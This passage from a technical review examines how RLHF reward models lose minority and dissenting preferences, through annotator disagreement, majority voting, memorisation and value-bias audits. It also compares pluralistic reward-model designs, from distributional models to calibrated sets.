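A search of preprints found no study that trains a reward model on a known majority and minority, probes it for the minority's decisions, compares the result with the base model and then intervenes. Chakraborty and colleagues come closest to the first step. They used simulated groups and measured accuracy separately for each, but they report no probes. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a pooled reward model on a minority's judgments, and the resulting model predicted those judgments well. Because fine-tuning changes the network, this doesn't show that the pooled model already represented the minority's preferences.

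The full experiment would need two groups to judge the same pairs of answers, with prompts that give no clue to who is judging. Suppose the groups disagree on 30% of the pairs. Researchers would train one reward model on an anonymous mixture of 80% majority and 20% minority judgments, freeze it, and train a probe to predict the minority's choices from the difference between the model's internal states for the two answers.

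Training and testing the probe only on disputed pairs would be a mistake, because the minority's choice on those pairs is always the opposite of the majority's, and a probe could succeed just by reversing the score. The table assumes a reward model that ranks every undisputed pair correctly and always scores the majority's choice higher on disputed pairs.

| Predictor of the minority's choice | Undisputed pairs | Disputed pairs | All pairs |
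|---|---|---|---|
| The model's score | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| The score reversed | 0% | 100% | 30% |

A probe has detected information that the score leaves out only if it does well in both columns. To do that, it has to distinguish the pairs on which the minority agrees with everyone else from the pairs on which the minority disagrees.

The next step is to run the same probe on the base model and on a reward model trained only on the majority's judgments. The majority-only model is the stricter comparison because it was also trained to judge answers. If the probe reaches 85% on the pooled model and 84% on the majority-only one, the minority's votes added almost nothing that the probe could use. The probe would then have learned the minority's taste from its own training labels, using features that any network of this kind computes. A real difference would be easier to see with only a few hundred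 labels, since a probe trained on less data depends more on how accessible the information already is.

Even if a probe passes these comparisons, the score may not use the information it detects. In the final state, we can calculate this directly, because adding an amount α of a direction u changes the score by α(w · u), which is zero if u is at right angles to w. It is therefore more informative to intervene in an earlier layer, where later layers can still pass the change on to the score.

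Researchers could remove the probe's direction there and measure the margins again. In the college-aid example, the minority's votes reduce a calibrated pooled model's margin in favour of omitting the grant to about 1.39. If the score uses the direction to represent those votes, removing it should widen the majority's margin on disputed pairs and leave the margin on undisputed pairs almost unchanged. General damage to the model would tend to make decisions more random on both kinds of pair, as it did in the helpfulness and harmlessness specialists. If removing the direction has no more effect than removing a random one, the network probably holds the minority's preference without using it in the score.

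## Whose preferences are lost in practice?

Much of the evidence so far comes from simulated groups, whose preferences the researchers chose. Real disagreement is harder to study because most public datasets record only one person's judgment of each pair of answers, or only the majority's. A preference can be lost at three stages. During collection, people may never see the answer they would have wanted. During labelling, a developer may reduce several votes to the majority's choice. During training, the reward model may fail to learn what the labels contain.

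### Why people disagree about answers

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four annotators, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each judged by three to five. They counted a pair as disputed if annotators chose different answers, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Annotators disputed 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

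The researchers then read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and sorted the reasons for disagreement into ten sources in four classes. One pair can have several sources, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Layout | 20% | 32% |
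| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal | Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal | Claiming to be unable to answer | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal | Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Error | Mistakes or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Errors contributed to 14% of the disagreements between annotators in one dataset and 24% in the other, so at least three quarters of disagreements had other causes. Even the error category covers mistakes in the answers, such as an invented fact that one annotator notices and another misses, rather than annotators' misclicks.

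The researchers inferred these causes by reading the answers, without asking the annotators to explain their choices or judge the same pair again. When two people choose differently between answers of different lengths, a likely reason is that they prefer different lengths, but one of them may have chosen carelessly. Three of the researchers classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, and their agreement was moderate (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

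### Decisive scores on pairs that divide people

The same team trained reward models with 8 billion parameters, some on the majority's choice for each pair and some on every individual vote. For each test pair, they converted the difference between the two answers' scores into the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. The table gives the average probabilities, where 50% would mean no preference.

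| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Disputed | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Disputed, with strong preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

In MultiPref, the models were about as confident on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. In HelpSteer2, they were 3 or 4 points less confident on disputed pairs, which is a weak signal of disagreement.

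This happens partly because majority labels discard how many annotators disagreed before training starts. Four annotators who disagree can split at most 3 to 1, so a model that matched their votes would average no more than 75% on MultiPref's disputed pairs. The model trained on majority labels averaged 79.8%.

The model trained on all votes gave an average of 66.3% for disputed pairs, which is reasonable, but it gave almost the same figure for pairs on which people agreed. Training on every vote made it less confident everywhere without teaching it which pairs divide people. In theory, the margin should record the split under pooled training, but this assumes unlimited data, and here each pair had at most five votes. These figures show that information about the split was lost, but not how often the minority was overruled, because the paper does not report which side the models took on disputed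 pairs.

### Preferences that never reach the data

Some users who tell a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss" would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, no annotator can record a preference for a religious one. The data then contains no disputed pair, so scoring each group separately on disputed pairs would not reveal that anything was missing.

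Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* to introduce a study of how often it happens. They surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each, three of which the researchers had selected to differ in values. Most prompts tested one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The second runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress personal autonomy.

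The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned secular and self-expressive, and only 41% of people had preference scores within the range the models covered. Part of that gap may be noise, because each person's score is based on a handful of choices per dimension. People who chose at random would also produce scores spread around the middle, where the human scores were centred.

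A second experiment avoids this problem because it does not rely on human choices. It used PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers. For each of the four values, a judge built on GPT-4o picked the PRISM answers that expressed that value better, and the researchers trained language models on these choices. The judge applied the same preference throughout the training data for each value, so the choices would have carried a strong signal if the answers had differed enough, but they did not. By the same judge's assessment, the fine-tuned models expressed the target value hardly more than the originals did, with win rates close to 50%.

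The researchers next had a single model write four answers to each prompt and told it that the answers should represent diverse values. Win rates rose to roughly 70–90%. The models could already write traditional and survival-oriented answers but seldom did so by default. On the survey prompts, the instruction raised the share of four-answer sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%.

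The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can directly measure disagreement on those prompts.

### What a majority vote removes

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examined what a majority vote removes from DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged whether a chatbot's replies were safe in the same 350 conversations. The dataset also records each person's age, gender, education and ethnicity.

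The researchers described each conversation by a list of facts, such as "the user asks for advice" or "the model changes the subject". They then fitted simple rules that predict when a person or group will call a reply unsafe. A reply counts as unsafe if all the facts in at least one rule are present. To test whether such rules recover real differences, they told one artificial judge to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The fitted rules correctly captured this difference.

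One rule separated Millennials from older judges. It applied when a user stated a falsehood as fact and the model answered kindly and changed the subject. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the model talked warmly about the wonders of nature before asking whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials as a group called this unsafe, while older judges were more likely to accept it.

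Oesterling and colleagues compared each group's safety rules with rules fitted to the majority verdict of all 123 judges. Most groups had their own rules for identifying replies that they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. These rules explained the least for Generation Z, women, white people and people with a college degree, the largest groups in their categories. By elimination, the majority vote lost more of the distinctive safety rules of Millennials and older generations, men, people who are not white, and people without a degree. Men were a minority of these judges, though not of the population, so which safety rules are kept depends on whom the developer recruits.

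The method can detect dissent only when a group is more cautious about a reply than the majority, because its rules can make a reply unsafe but never safe. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority. This would protect people who want more caution, but it would make the rules even stricter for anyone who already thinks the majority is too cautious.

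**Acceptable alternatives** can also disappear when a developer keeps only the winning answer. Malaysians can reasonably date their country's independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that a single target can suppress a valid answer. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people saw each prompt, and each marked three answers separately as acceptable or not.

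For 85 of the prompts (79%), two or more answers were each accepted by at least two of the three judges. A developer who kept only the most widely accepted answer to each of these prompts would discard others that most judges also accepted. On one prompt, about using the Malay language in a private company, all three judges accepted a pragmatic answer, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business practice.

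The 79% figure is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks, because random judgments would produce about the same result. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If each judgment were independent and random, with a 65% chance of "acceptable", an answer would get at least two of three votes 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have two or more such answers. All three judges accepted the same two or more answers on 21.5% of prompts, only slightly above the 18% or so expected by chance. The participants' written reasons do suggest that many of them had thought about their judgments. But the 79% figure shows only that people readily accept more than one answer, not that they agree on which answers are acceptable.

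Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model either. A reward model scores every answer, so a second acceptable answer can still score nearly as high as the first. The larger risk is that developers will make people choose between two answers they find equally acceptable, because the data will then record one answer as preferred when nobody particularly preferred it.

### What training does with rare preferences

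Even if a preference reaches the training labels, a reward model may learn it only as a set of exceptions. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this on PRISM and on the English part of Community Alignment. They trained reward models on 25 different subsets of each dataset, so that each pair was in the training data for 20 models and missing for five. Memorisation is the difference between two averages:

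memorisation = P(correct choice | pair in training) − P(correct choice | pair not in training)

If the models give the chosen answer an average probability of 90% when trained on the pair and 40% when not, the pair's memorisation is 0.5. The researchers held out whole users rather than single pairs, so the second average measures how well the models predict the choices of people whose judgments were not in their training data.

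The models relied heavily on general rules, for example that people prefer longer answers and answers that do what the user asked. When a user preferred a shorter answer, the models tended to get the pair right only if they had trained on it. In many of the most heavily memorised pairs in PRISM, the user chose a brief reply, sometimes a single word. A similar pattern held for users who preferred a refusal.

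This matters for anyone with an uncommon taste. A reward model can memorise one user's recorded choices of short answers and still favour long answers on new prompts. Its training accuracy would then suggest that it had learned the user's preference. The experiments with swapped labels showed that reward models also memorise random errors, so a high memorisation score doesn't show whether a choice reflects a rare taste or a mistake.

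Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the models memorised easy pairs more than difficult ones. The best predictor of performance on training pairs was how strongly people preferred the chosen answer. On political controversies, where the right choice depends on the user's views, the models did moderately well whether or not they had trained on the pair. The researchers call this a misallocation, because an ideal model would use general rules for obvious cases and memorise the difficult ones. In PRISM, however, the training objective used the strength of each user's preference, which may partly explain the result. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the researchers estimated that strength from other users' judgments and did not train on it directly.

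One group in Community Alignment, people with at most a secondary education, fared noticeably worse on unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in this group's command of English or in the topics its members discussed. But nearly all of its members joined in a second round of recruitment, which the dataset's creators added to include more people with less education, so the gap could come from their preferences or from something else about that round. The estimates are also noisy, with only five held-out models per pair. The main experiments used a network of 1 billion parameters, and a smaller test with a larger network led to the same conclusions.

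### Which groups and topics fare worst?

Audits of finished models can show whose views score poorly, but not at which stage a preference was lost. The clearest pattern is low scores for people with traditional and religious values.

In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested two public reward models and four general language models acting as judges. GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides on a question from the World Values Survey, and the researchers recorded which side each model chose when given no information about the user. All six consistently favoured the more secular answers, which gave less importance to God, national pride and respect for authority. The models differed on abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted.

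The models tended to favour secular and self-expressive values, which only 29% of about 94,000 survey respondents held. A larger share, 41%, held traditional and survival values, the opposite on both dimensions. The survey's respondents are not a perfect sample of the world, and the audit used only 24 conversations, but the direction of the result matches what Zhang, Milli and colleagues found in language models' default answers.

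Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven public reward models with the answers of 60 American demographic groups to 493 opinion-poll questions. Each model scored every possible answer to each question, and Elle converted the scores into probabilities and measured how closely these matched each group's actual answers. Groups with more extreme political views and some religious groups were among the worst matched. People from the American South and people with less formal education were the best matched, and people earning under $30,000 also ranked well.

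The models ranked the groups similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67. Their rankings were most alike for income groups (0.91) and almost unrelated for US citizenship (0.05). Telling a model which group to answer for had little effect on how closely it matched that group.

Elle's method has a weakness that could produce some of this ranking. If a reward model gives all the options similar scores, the resulting probabilities are nearly even, so they match a group split 50/50 well and a group split 90/10 badly, whatever the groups believe. Religious and strongly ideological groups may rank low partly because their members agree with one another. This could also explain why less educated Americans look well represented in Elle's ranking while less educated users of Community Alignment do not. Elle ran the models in 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

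Finished AI assistants give advice that fits some countries' values better than others'. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared answers from Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini with the values people report in each country. In the two most collectivist countries compared, Nigeria and India, the assistants' advice was more individualist than local values, by 1.85 and 0.82 points respectively. Japan was the exception, since all three assistants gave advice that was less individualist than Japanese respondents' values, by 0.43 points on average. These gaps could come from the models' pretraining text as much as from any reward model.

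A reward model can also score the same answer differently depending on who asks. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only the user's race or gender in the prompt. The reward model scored an identical answer 0.243 points higher on average when the user was white rather than black, and 0.236 points higher when the user was male rather than female. Switching the prompt from a black user to a white one raised scores by 0.331 points for answers written for a white user and by 0.153 for answers written for a black user. An equal increase would do no harm, but this difference encourages the assistant to give different answers to users of different races, even when their questions are otherwise the same.

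### How much of the lost dissent was real?

All of these studies treat a recorded judgment as somebody's preference, an assumption that can fail. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when researchers asked the same people the same political questions at different times, the answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion and answered anyway.

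Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many judgments used to train reward models may not be genuine preferences. They distinguish genuine preferences from three other kinds of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no view. A constructed preference is formed on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A measurement artefact comes from the task itself, for instance when an annotator misreads it. If a dissenting vote is a non-attitude, no one's preference is lost when the majority overrules it.

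In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model a score of 87 and then 54. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person's ratings of identical text differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference.

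Those 44 cases were all inconsistent to begin with, so they don't show that most judgments are empty. They came from a set of 683 near-identical pairs, and in 80% of those pairs the two ratings were within 15 points of each other. People's choices can also be stable even when their ratings aren't. A person who is unsure whether a greeting deserves 50 or 100 may still reliably prefer it to a rude reply, and a reward model trained on comparisons learns only from that preference.

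Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts that had the same meaning but different wording, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

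The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the less consistent half, so the inconsistent annotators lowered the average harm rating instead of canceling out as noise. Annotators' demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, which suggests that filtering out inconsistent annotators was not simply a proxy for excluding one social group.

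Filtering out inconsistent annotators may still have excluded a point of view. An annotator who rates every prompt at 100 is perfectly consistent, while one who uses the middle of the scale has room to vary. Removing inconsistent annotators can therefore remove moderate ones, and some verdicts may have flipped for that reason rather than because noise was removed. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

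Even so, the objection applies to much of the evidence above. The annotators in *Diverging Preferences* and the participants in *Hidden Consensus* judged each pair only once. The objection could also help explain why the personal settings that Eldagla and colleagues learned from PRISM predicted a user's choices no better than a stranger's settings did, although a weak method would give the same result.

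### Asking the same person again

Asking people twice can do more than tell fixed camps from a uniform population. It can also measure how much of the disagreement is stable. Let pᵢ be the probability that person i chooses answer A, and let p̄ be the average over everybody. Two different people disagree with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄), and one person asked twice gives different answers with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Averaged over people, the difference is

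disagreement between people − disagreement with oneself = 2 × Var(pᵢ)

The right side is zero if everyone has the same probabilities, and it grows as people's stable preferences move apart.

In the college-aid example, 80% of votes favour leaving the grant out. Suppose 72% of people always choose that answer, 12% always choose the one that explains the grant, and 16% have no view and toss a coin. Two strangers would disagree 32% of the time, while the average person, asked twice, would contradict themselves 8% of the time. Three quarters of the disagreement between strangers would therefore come from stable differences in what people prefer.

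Removing everyone who gives a different answer when asked again cuts the minority's share from 20% to about 17%. With many repetitions, almost all the coin-tossers drop out and the share falls to 14%. A calibrated pooled margin would then rise from ln 4 (1.39) to ln 6 (1.79). Part of the original dissent was therefore noise, but a firm minority remains, and a single score still ranks the majority's choice above theirs. The same procedure would leave no minority in the earlier population, where 60% have a fixed choice and 40% toss a coin.

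Researchers who ask people to judge the same pair twice should leave time between the two judgments, because people who remember their first judgment may repeat it to seem consistent. They should also swap the order of the two responses, since someone who always clicks the first one would otherwise look consistent. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning tests whether preferences depend on phrasing. A developer could do all this on a small sample of pairs instead of paying for every judgment twice.

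Asking people to repeat their judgments cannot expose a misunderstanding that they apply consistently. DICES raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but Oesterling and colleagues fitted rules to the ratings and found that some raters were judging the whole conversation and marking it unsafe whenever the user said something harmful. Clearer instructions would correct this mistake. Other raters thought that a chatbot should openly refuse a harmful request rather than change the subject. The instructions left this unclear, and the developer needed to settle it. Telling such cases apart requires asking people for their reasons or comparing the rules that best predict their choices.

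Whether an unstable judgment should count depends on why the developer asked for it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. If they stand in for the developer and apply its standards to new cases, dissent is an error to correct. If they supply evidence about a fact, a majority vote can be sensible, because many fallible judges are often right collectively. But when the fact is what a community thinks, the size of the split is part of what the developer is trying to measure. If annotators are a representative sample of the public with some authority over how the system behaves, majority rule is one of several ways to settle disagreements, and it needs a moral justification. Elections count the votes of people who made up their minds on the day, so under this third role it is not obvious that a developer may discard a judgment merely because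 the person might have judged differently a week later.

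## Which designs let one model keep the disagreement?

A reward model that gives each answer only one score cannot represent both sides when people disagree about which of two answers is better. To make dissenting judgments count, each design below adds a spread around the score, an input that describes the person, or more reward models.

| Design | What it must be told | What happens to a person unlike any group | One network or several |
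|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional model | Which answer won each comparison | Their votes widen the spread | One |
| Mixture | Which judgments came from the same person, and how many groups to look for | They join the nearest group | One per group |
| Gated model | Facts about the user | They get a blend of the groups' scores | One, with several outputs |
| Latent model | A few of the user's choices | They get their own position, which is unreliable far from the training users | One |
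| Low-rank model | A few of the user's choices | They get a new combination of shared tastes | One, with several outputs |
| Pairwise-calibrated set | Several people's votes on each pair | Their votes shift the shares | Several |

### A spread of scores for each answer

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, gives each answer a probability distribution over scores. In the mean-and-variance version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, which together define a bell curve. The model then compares two answers as if it drew one score from each curve:

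P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The loss is −ln of the probability the formula gives the judge's choice.

Votes on a single pair of answers aren't enough to estimate the spread of their scores. An 80/20 vote fits a gap of 0.84 between the means with a combined standard deviation of 1, and it fits a gap of 8.4 with a combined standard deviation of 10 equally well. Estimating an answer's spread requires comparing it with many others, because a divisive answer loses to poor answers and beats good ones unusually often. For example, if all opponents have σ = 1, an answer with σ = 1 beats an opponent two points below it 92% of the time, while an answer with σ = 3 does so only 74% of the time. Against an opponent two points above, the figures are 8% and 26%.

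In the categorical version, the network instead outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. Unlike a bell curve, this distribution can have two peaks, one for each camp.

To measure disagreement across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average σ²)

The measure r² is the share of the variation in scores that the prompt and answer explain. The rest comes from hidden context. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the mean-and-variance version gave an r² of 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, respectively. The models had no labels showing which criterion applied, so r² detected the conflict from the comparisons alone.

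The same models then chose between a safe and a harmful reply to prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A developer can rank replies by mean score or, more cautiously, by the 0.01 quantile, the value that a reply's score has a 1% chance of falling below.

| Model trained on the combined data | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
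| Mean-and-variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When the developer ranked replies by their mean scores, both distributional models did worse than the standard one. Learning the spread of scores helped only when the developer used it to rank replies cautiously, by the low end of their spread. This worked because a harmful reply is often helpful too, so its scores spread widely and its low end falls far enough to count against it.

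Cautious ranking protects people whom an answer would harm, but it also favours whichever kind of answer is common among the candidates, which can work against an answer that a minority needs. Suppose most candidate answers about paying for college leave out the Pell Grant. An answer that explains it loses to nearly all of them by about 80 to 20, whatever their quality, so the model gives it a wide spread and the cautious ranking places it lower. If most candidates explained the grant, an answer omitting it would have the wide spread and rank lower instead.

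The formula also draws the two scores independently, although the same person judges both answers. Suppose two answers both explain the grant, and everyone prefers the one that is slightly better written. People disagree about each of these answers when it is compared with one that omits the grant, so both scores should have wide spreads. But independent draws from two wide, overlapping curves can't produce a unanimous preference, so the model has to understate either the disagreement about the grant or the agreement about the writing.

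A wide spread shows that judgments conflict, but it doesn't show who made them or, if the votes are anonymous, whether the dissenters hold a firm view.

A simpler method, described in *Beyond the Binary*, keeps one score and adjusts its margins. A language model simulates ten judgments of each training pair, and the reward model is trained to separate the two answers by a larger margin where those judgments agree. On 106 test pairs whose prompts had several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and estimated vote shares rose from 0.57 to 0.63. The estimates came from three annotators who guessed how ten people would vote. This method can make the size of the margin more informative, but the model still rejects the minority's preferred answer whenever that answer scores lower.

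### Finding groups that nobody has labelled

A mixture of reward models has a separate model for each group and works out from people's choices who belongs where. The method that Chakraborty and colleagues use is a form of expectation–maximisation, which alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each person to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of their recorded choices together.
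2. Retrain each reward model on the judgments of the people assigned to it.

The two steps repeat until the assignments settle. The developer has to know which judgments came from the same person, because a person's group becomes clear only over many judgments. Suppose one model gives each of a person's choices a 60% chance and the other gives each a 40% chance. One choice favours the first model by 1.5 to 1, five choices by 7.6 to 1, and twenty by about 3,300 to 1.

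In the experiments with simulated users, this procedure put every user in the correct group after four rounds, for all three pairs of groups. But the conditions were easy, because the 60 training users were divided equally between two groups with sharply different instructions, and the researchers told the algorithm to look for two groups.

A small group is harder to find because the algorithm searches for the division that best explains the data. Suppose people split 50/50 over long and short answers and 90/10 over secular and religious advice, and the two splits are unrelated. If each person's preferences are fixed, separating people by taste in length lowers the training loss by 0.69 per comparison about length, while separating them by taste in advice lowers it by only 0.33 per comparison about religion. If the data contain equal numbers of the two kinds of comparison, a mixture of two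 models will separate people by taste in length, and each model will still favor secular advice even though a tenth of its members prefer religious advice. The developer could allow more groups, but each would then have less data to learn from.

### Scores weighted for each person

A gated model computes several scores for each answer and uses a small network, the gate, to decide how much each score counts. For user u,

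r(answer, u) = g₁(u) × r₁(answer) + g₂(u) × r₂(answer) + …

where the weights g are positive and add up to 1. The gate's input determines whether this keeps disagreement. ArmoRM's gate receives only the prompt, so two students who send the same question get the same weights and the same ranking. A gate that receives facts about the student can rank the grant answer first for one and second for the other.

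If the facts are uninformative, the gate gives everyone much the same weights and so averages the groups' scores, as an output ensemble does.

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) tests at large scale whether such a model can recover groups. The AllotNet model predicts choices in Allot, an online study in which participants decide who should get scarce humanitarian aid. It has eight sets of weights over 15 features of each option, and a gate blends them based on the participant's language, country, device, answering speed and similar facts. Real answers do not show the correct weights, so Nowak first wrote down a hidden set of moral views for an artificial population with eight types of person and generated 5.6 million sessions from those views. Dropping unusable responses left about 98 million choices.

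AllotNet ranked seven ethical criteria in the order planted for the population as a whole. When each session was assigned to a type, 83.5% fell in a cluster dominated by their true type. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for random grouping and 1 for a perfect match, was 0.67. Training never used the types as labels. Nowak had also planted a bias towards one's own group that was weak overall and concentrated in a minority of people. The model put this bias mainly in one of its eight sets of weights, as a design meant to preserve minority preferences should.

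However, the artificial population suited AllotNet. It had as many types of people as the model had sets of weights, and these people chose by adding up weighted criteria, as the model does. Each type also had its own habits, such as how often its members skipped a question or reconsidered, and the gate received measures of both. The gate may therefore have distinguished some types by these habits rather than by their values, and real people with the same moral views need not share such habits.

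Nowak had no real data to train on because the study had so far collected only 206 test responses. The full study should produce several thousand comparisons for each part of the sample, and Nowak plans to compare AllotNet with a standard statistical model better suited to small samples. The experiment shows that one small network can keep several conflicting sets of preferences apart when the data are plentiful and the user's characteristics reveal their group.

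A participant whose views match no type gets a blend of the eight sets of weights, which always stays within their range. If someone cares more about one criterion than any of the eight sets reflects, the blend will give that criterion too little weight, though the model adds a small correction.

### Placing a person from a few choices

Facts such as language and country are weak clues to what someone prefers, so a latent model uses the person's own choices instead. In variational preference learning, which Poddar and co-workers proposed in 2024, one network takes a few of a user's past comparisons and outputs a bell curve over z, a short list of numbers describing the user's preferences. The reward model takes z as an extra input. Training favours values of z that make the user's choices probable, and penalises bell curves that are far from a standard one. The penalty gives the model a sensible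 starting guess about a user who has made few choices.

With only two possible positions, the inference is simple to calculate. A new student has a 20% chance of belonging to the minority before making any choices. On pairs where the groups disagree, majority members choose A 88% of the time, and minority members choose B equally often. If the student chooses B on one of these pairs, the chance of belonging to the minority rises to 65%, and after a second B it rises to 93%. Choices on which both groups agree don't change the probability. A few well-chosen questions therefore identify a user's group better than a long history of ordinary ones, and a user who has answered nothing still gets mostly the majority's ranking.

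Low-rank reward models such as *LoRe* represent each person's preferences as a set of weights on shared scores. For a new user, the developer freezes the scores and fits only the weights, which takes far less data than training a new reward model. The model can easily represent a student who combines the shared tastes in unusual proportions, but not one who cares mainly about humour if none of the scores measures it. Adding a humour score requires retraining the network on data from people who share that taste, and there may be few of them.

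A latent model is more flexible because the network can turn z into any ranking, but the network learns what values of z mean only from its training users. If none of them resembled the new user, it has to extrapolate.

Personal information helped with PAFO's simulated users, but the settings that Eldagla and colleagues learned for real people gave no advantage. Even a design that can represent each person's preferences can learn them only if that person's choices reveal them.

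### A small set that matches the vote

Halpern and colleagues turn pairwise calibration from a test into a training goal. A set of reward models is ε-calibrated if the squared gap between the models' weighted vote and the people's vote, averaged over pairs of answers, is at most ε.

A set of about 1/ε models is provably enough, however large the population. As in an opinion poll, k people are picked at random, and the set gets one reward model for each. If a share p of the population prefers A, the share of models preferring A has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 models, the typical gap is therefore at most 10 percentage points. Some choice of 25 people must do at least as well as the average choice.

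This guarantees that a good set exists but doesn't show how to find it. A developer can't ask people for their complete reward functions, only for their votes on a few pairs. Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set in every case, even when there is only one prompt and the exact vote shares are known.

The practical method trains the models one at a time. The first learns the vote shares. Each later model learns what the existing set still gets wrong, and the algorithm then readjusts all the weights. The experiments used sets of eight models built from Llama-3-8B on four datasets, each with several judgments per pair. Two to four models were enough to match unseen votes better than any single model that picks a side, and the gains tapered off at about six.

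A single model can easily meet that standard. On an 80/20 pair, a model that always picks a side has a squared error of 0.04, but an ordinary reward model whose margin corresponds to 80% has no error. Unlike the single model, the set includes models, with a fifth of the weight, that rank the minority's answer first. A developer can get a policy that writes such answers by training it on one of these models.

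The votes are also noisy. If four people judge a pair that divides the population 80/20, the share they report has an expected squared error of 0.04, the same as always siding with the majority. This noise adds the same amount to the expected error of every set, so it doesn't change which set is best, but it makes small improvements hard to see.

Halpern and colleagues also want to exclude extreme reward models. They measure how often each model disagrees with a randomly chosen person and call a model an outlier if its rate is several times the lowest rate any model could achieve. They prove that a well-calibrated set can't give outliers too much weight, and that removing them does limited damage to calibration.

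But a sizeable minority's model can meet this definition of an outlier. Suppose 20% of people reverse the majority's choice on every pair. The majority's model disagrees with a random person 20% of the time, which is the lowest rate possible, and the minority's model does so 80% of the time. If the developer removes every model whose rate is more than three times the lowest, the minority's model is removed, and the remaining set always agrees with the majority. This is consistent with the theorem, because its bound on the damage is loose at that setting.

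Once the set exists, a developer can train one policy for each reward model. The system can then show users several answers or combine them into one, let each user pick a policy, or choose a policy at random in proportion to its weight. Only letting users pick reliably gives a poorer student the grant information. Random choice would give it to one student in five, regardless of income.

### How a policy can still narrow

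Even if a reward model keeps the disagreement, the assistant trained with it may not. Fine-tuning can amplify the majority's view until minority answers almost disappear, an effect called preference collapse. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that when optimisation is strong, even a small gap in reward can shift a large amount of probability, as it did in the college-aid example at β = 5.

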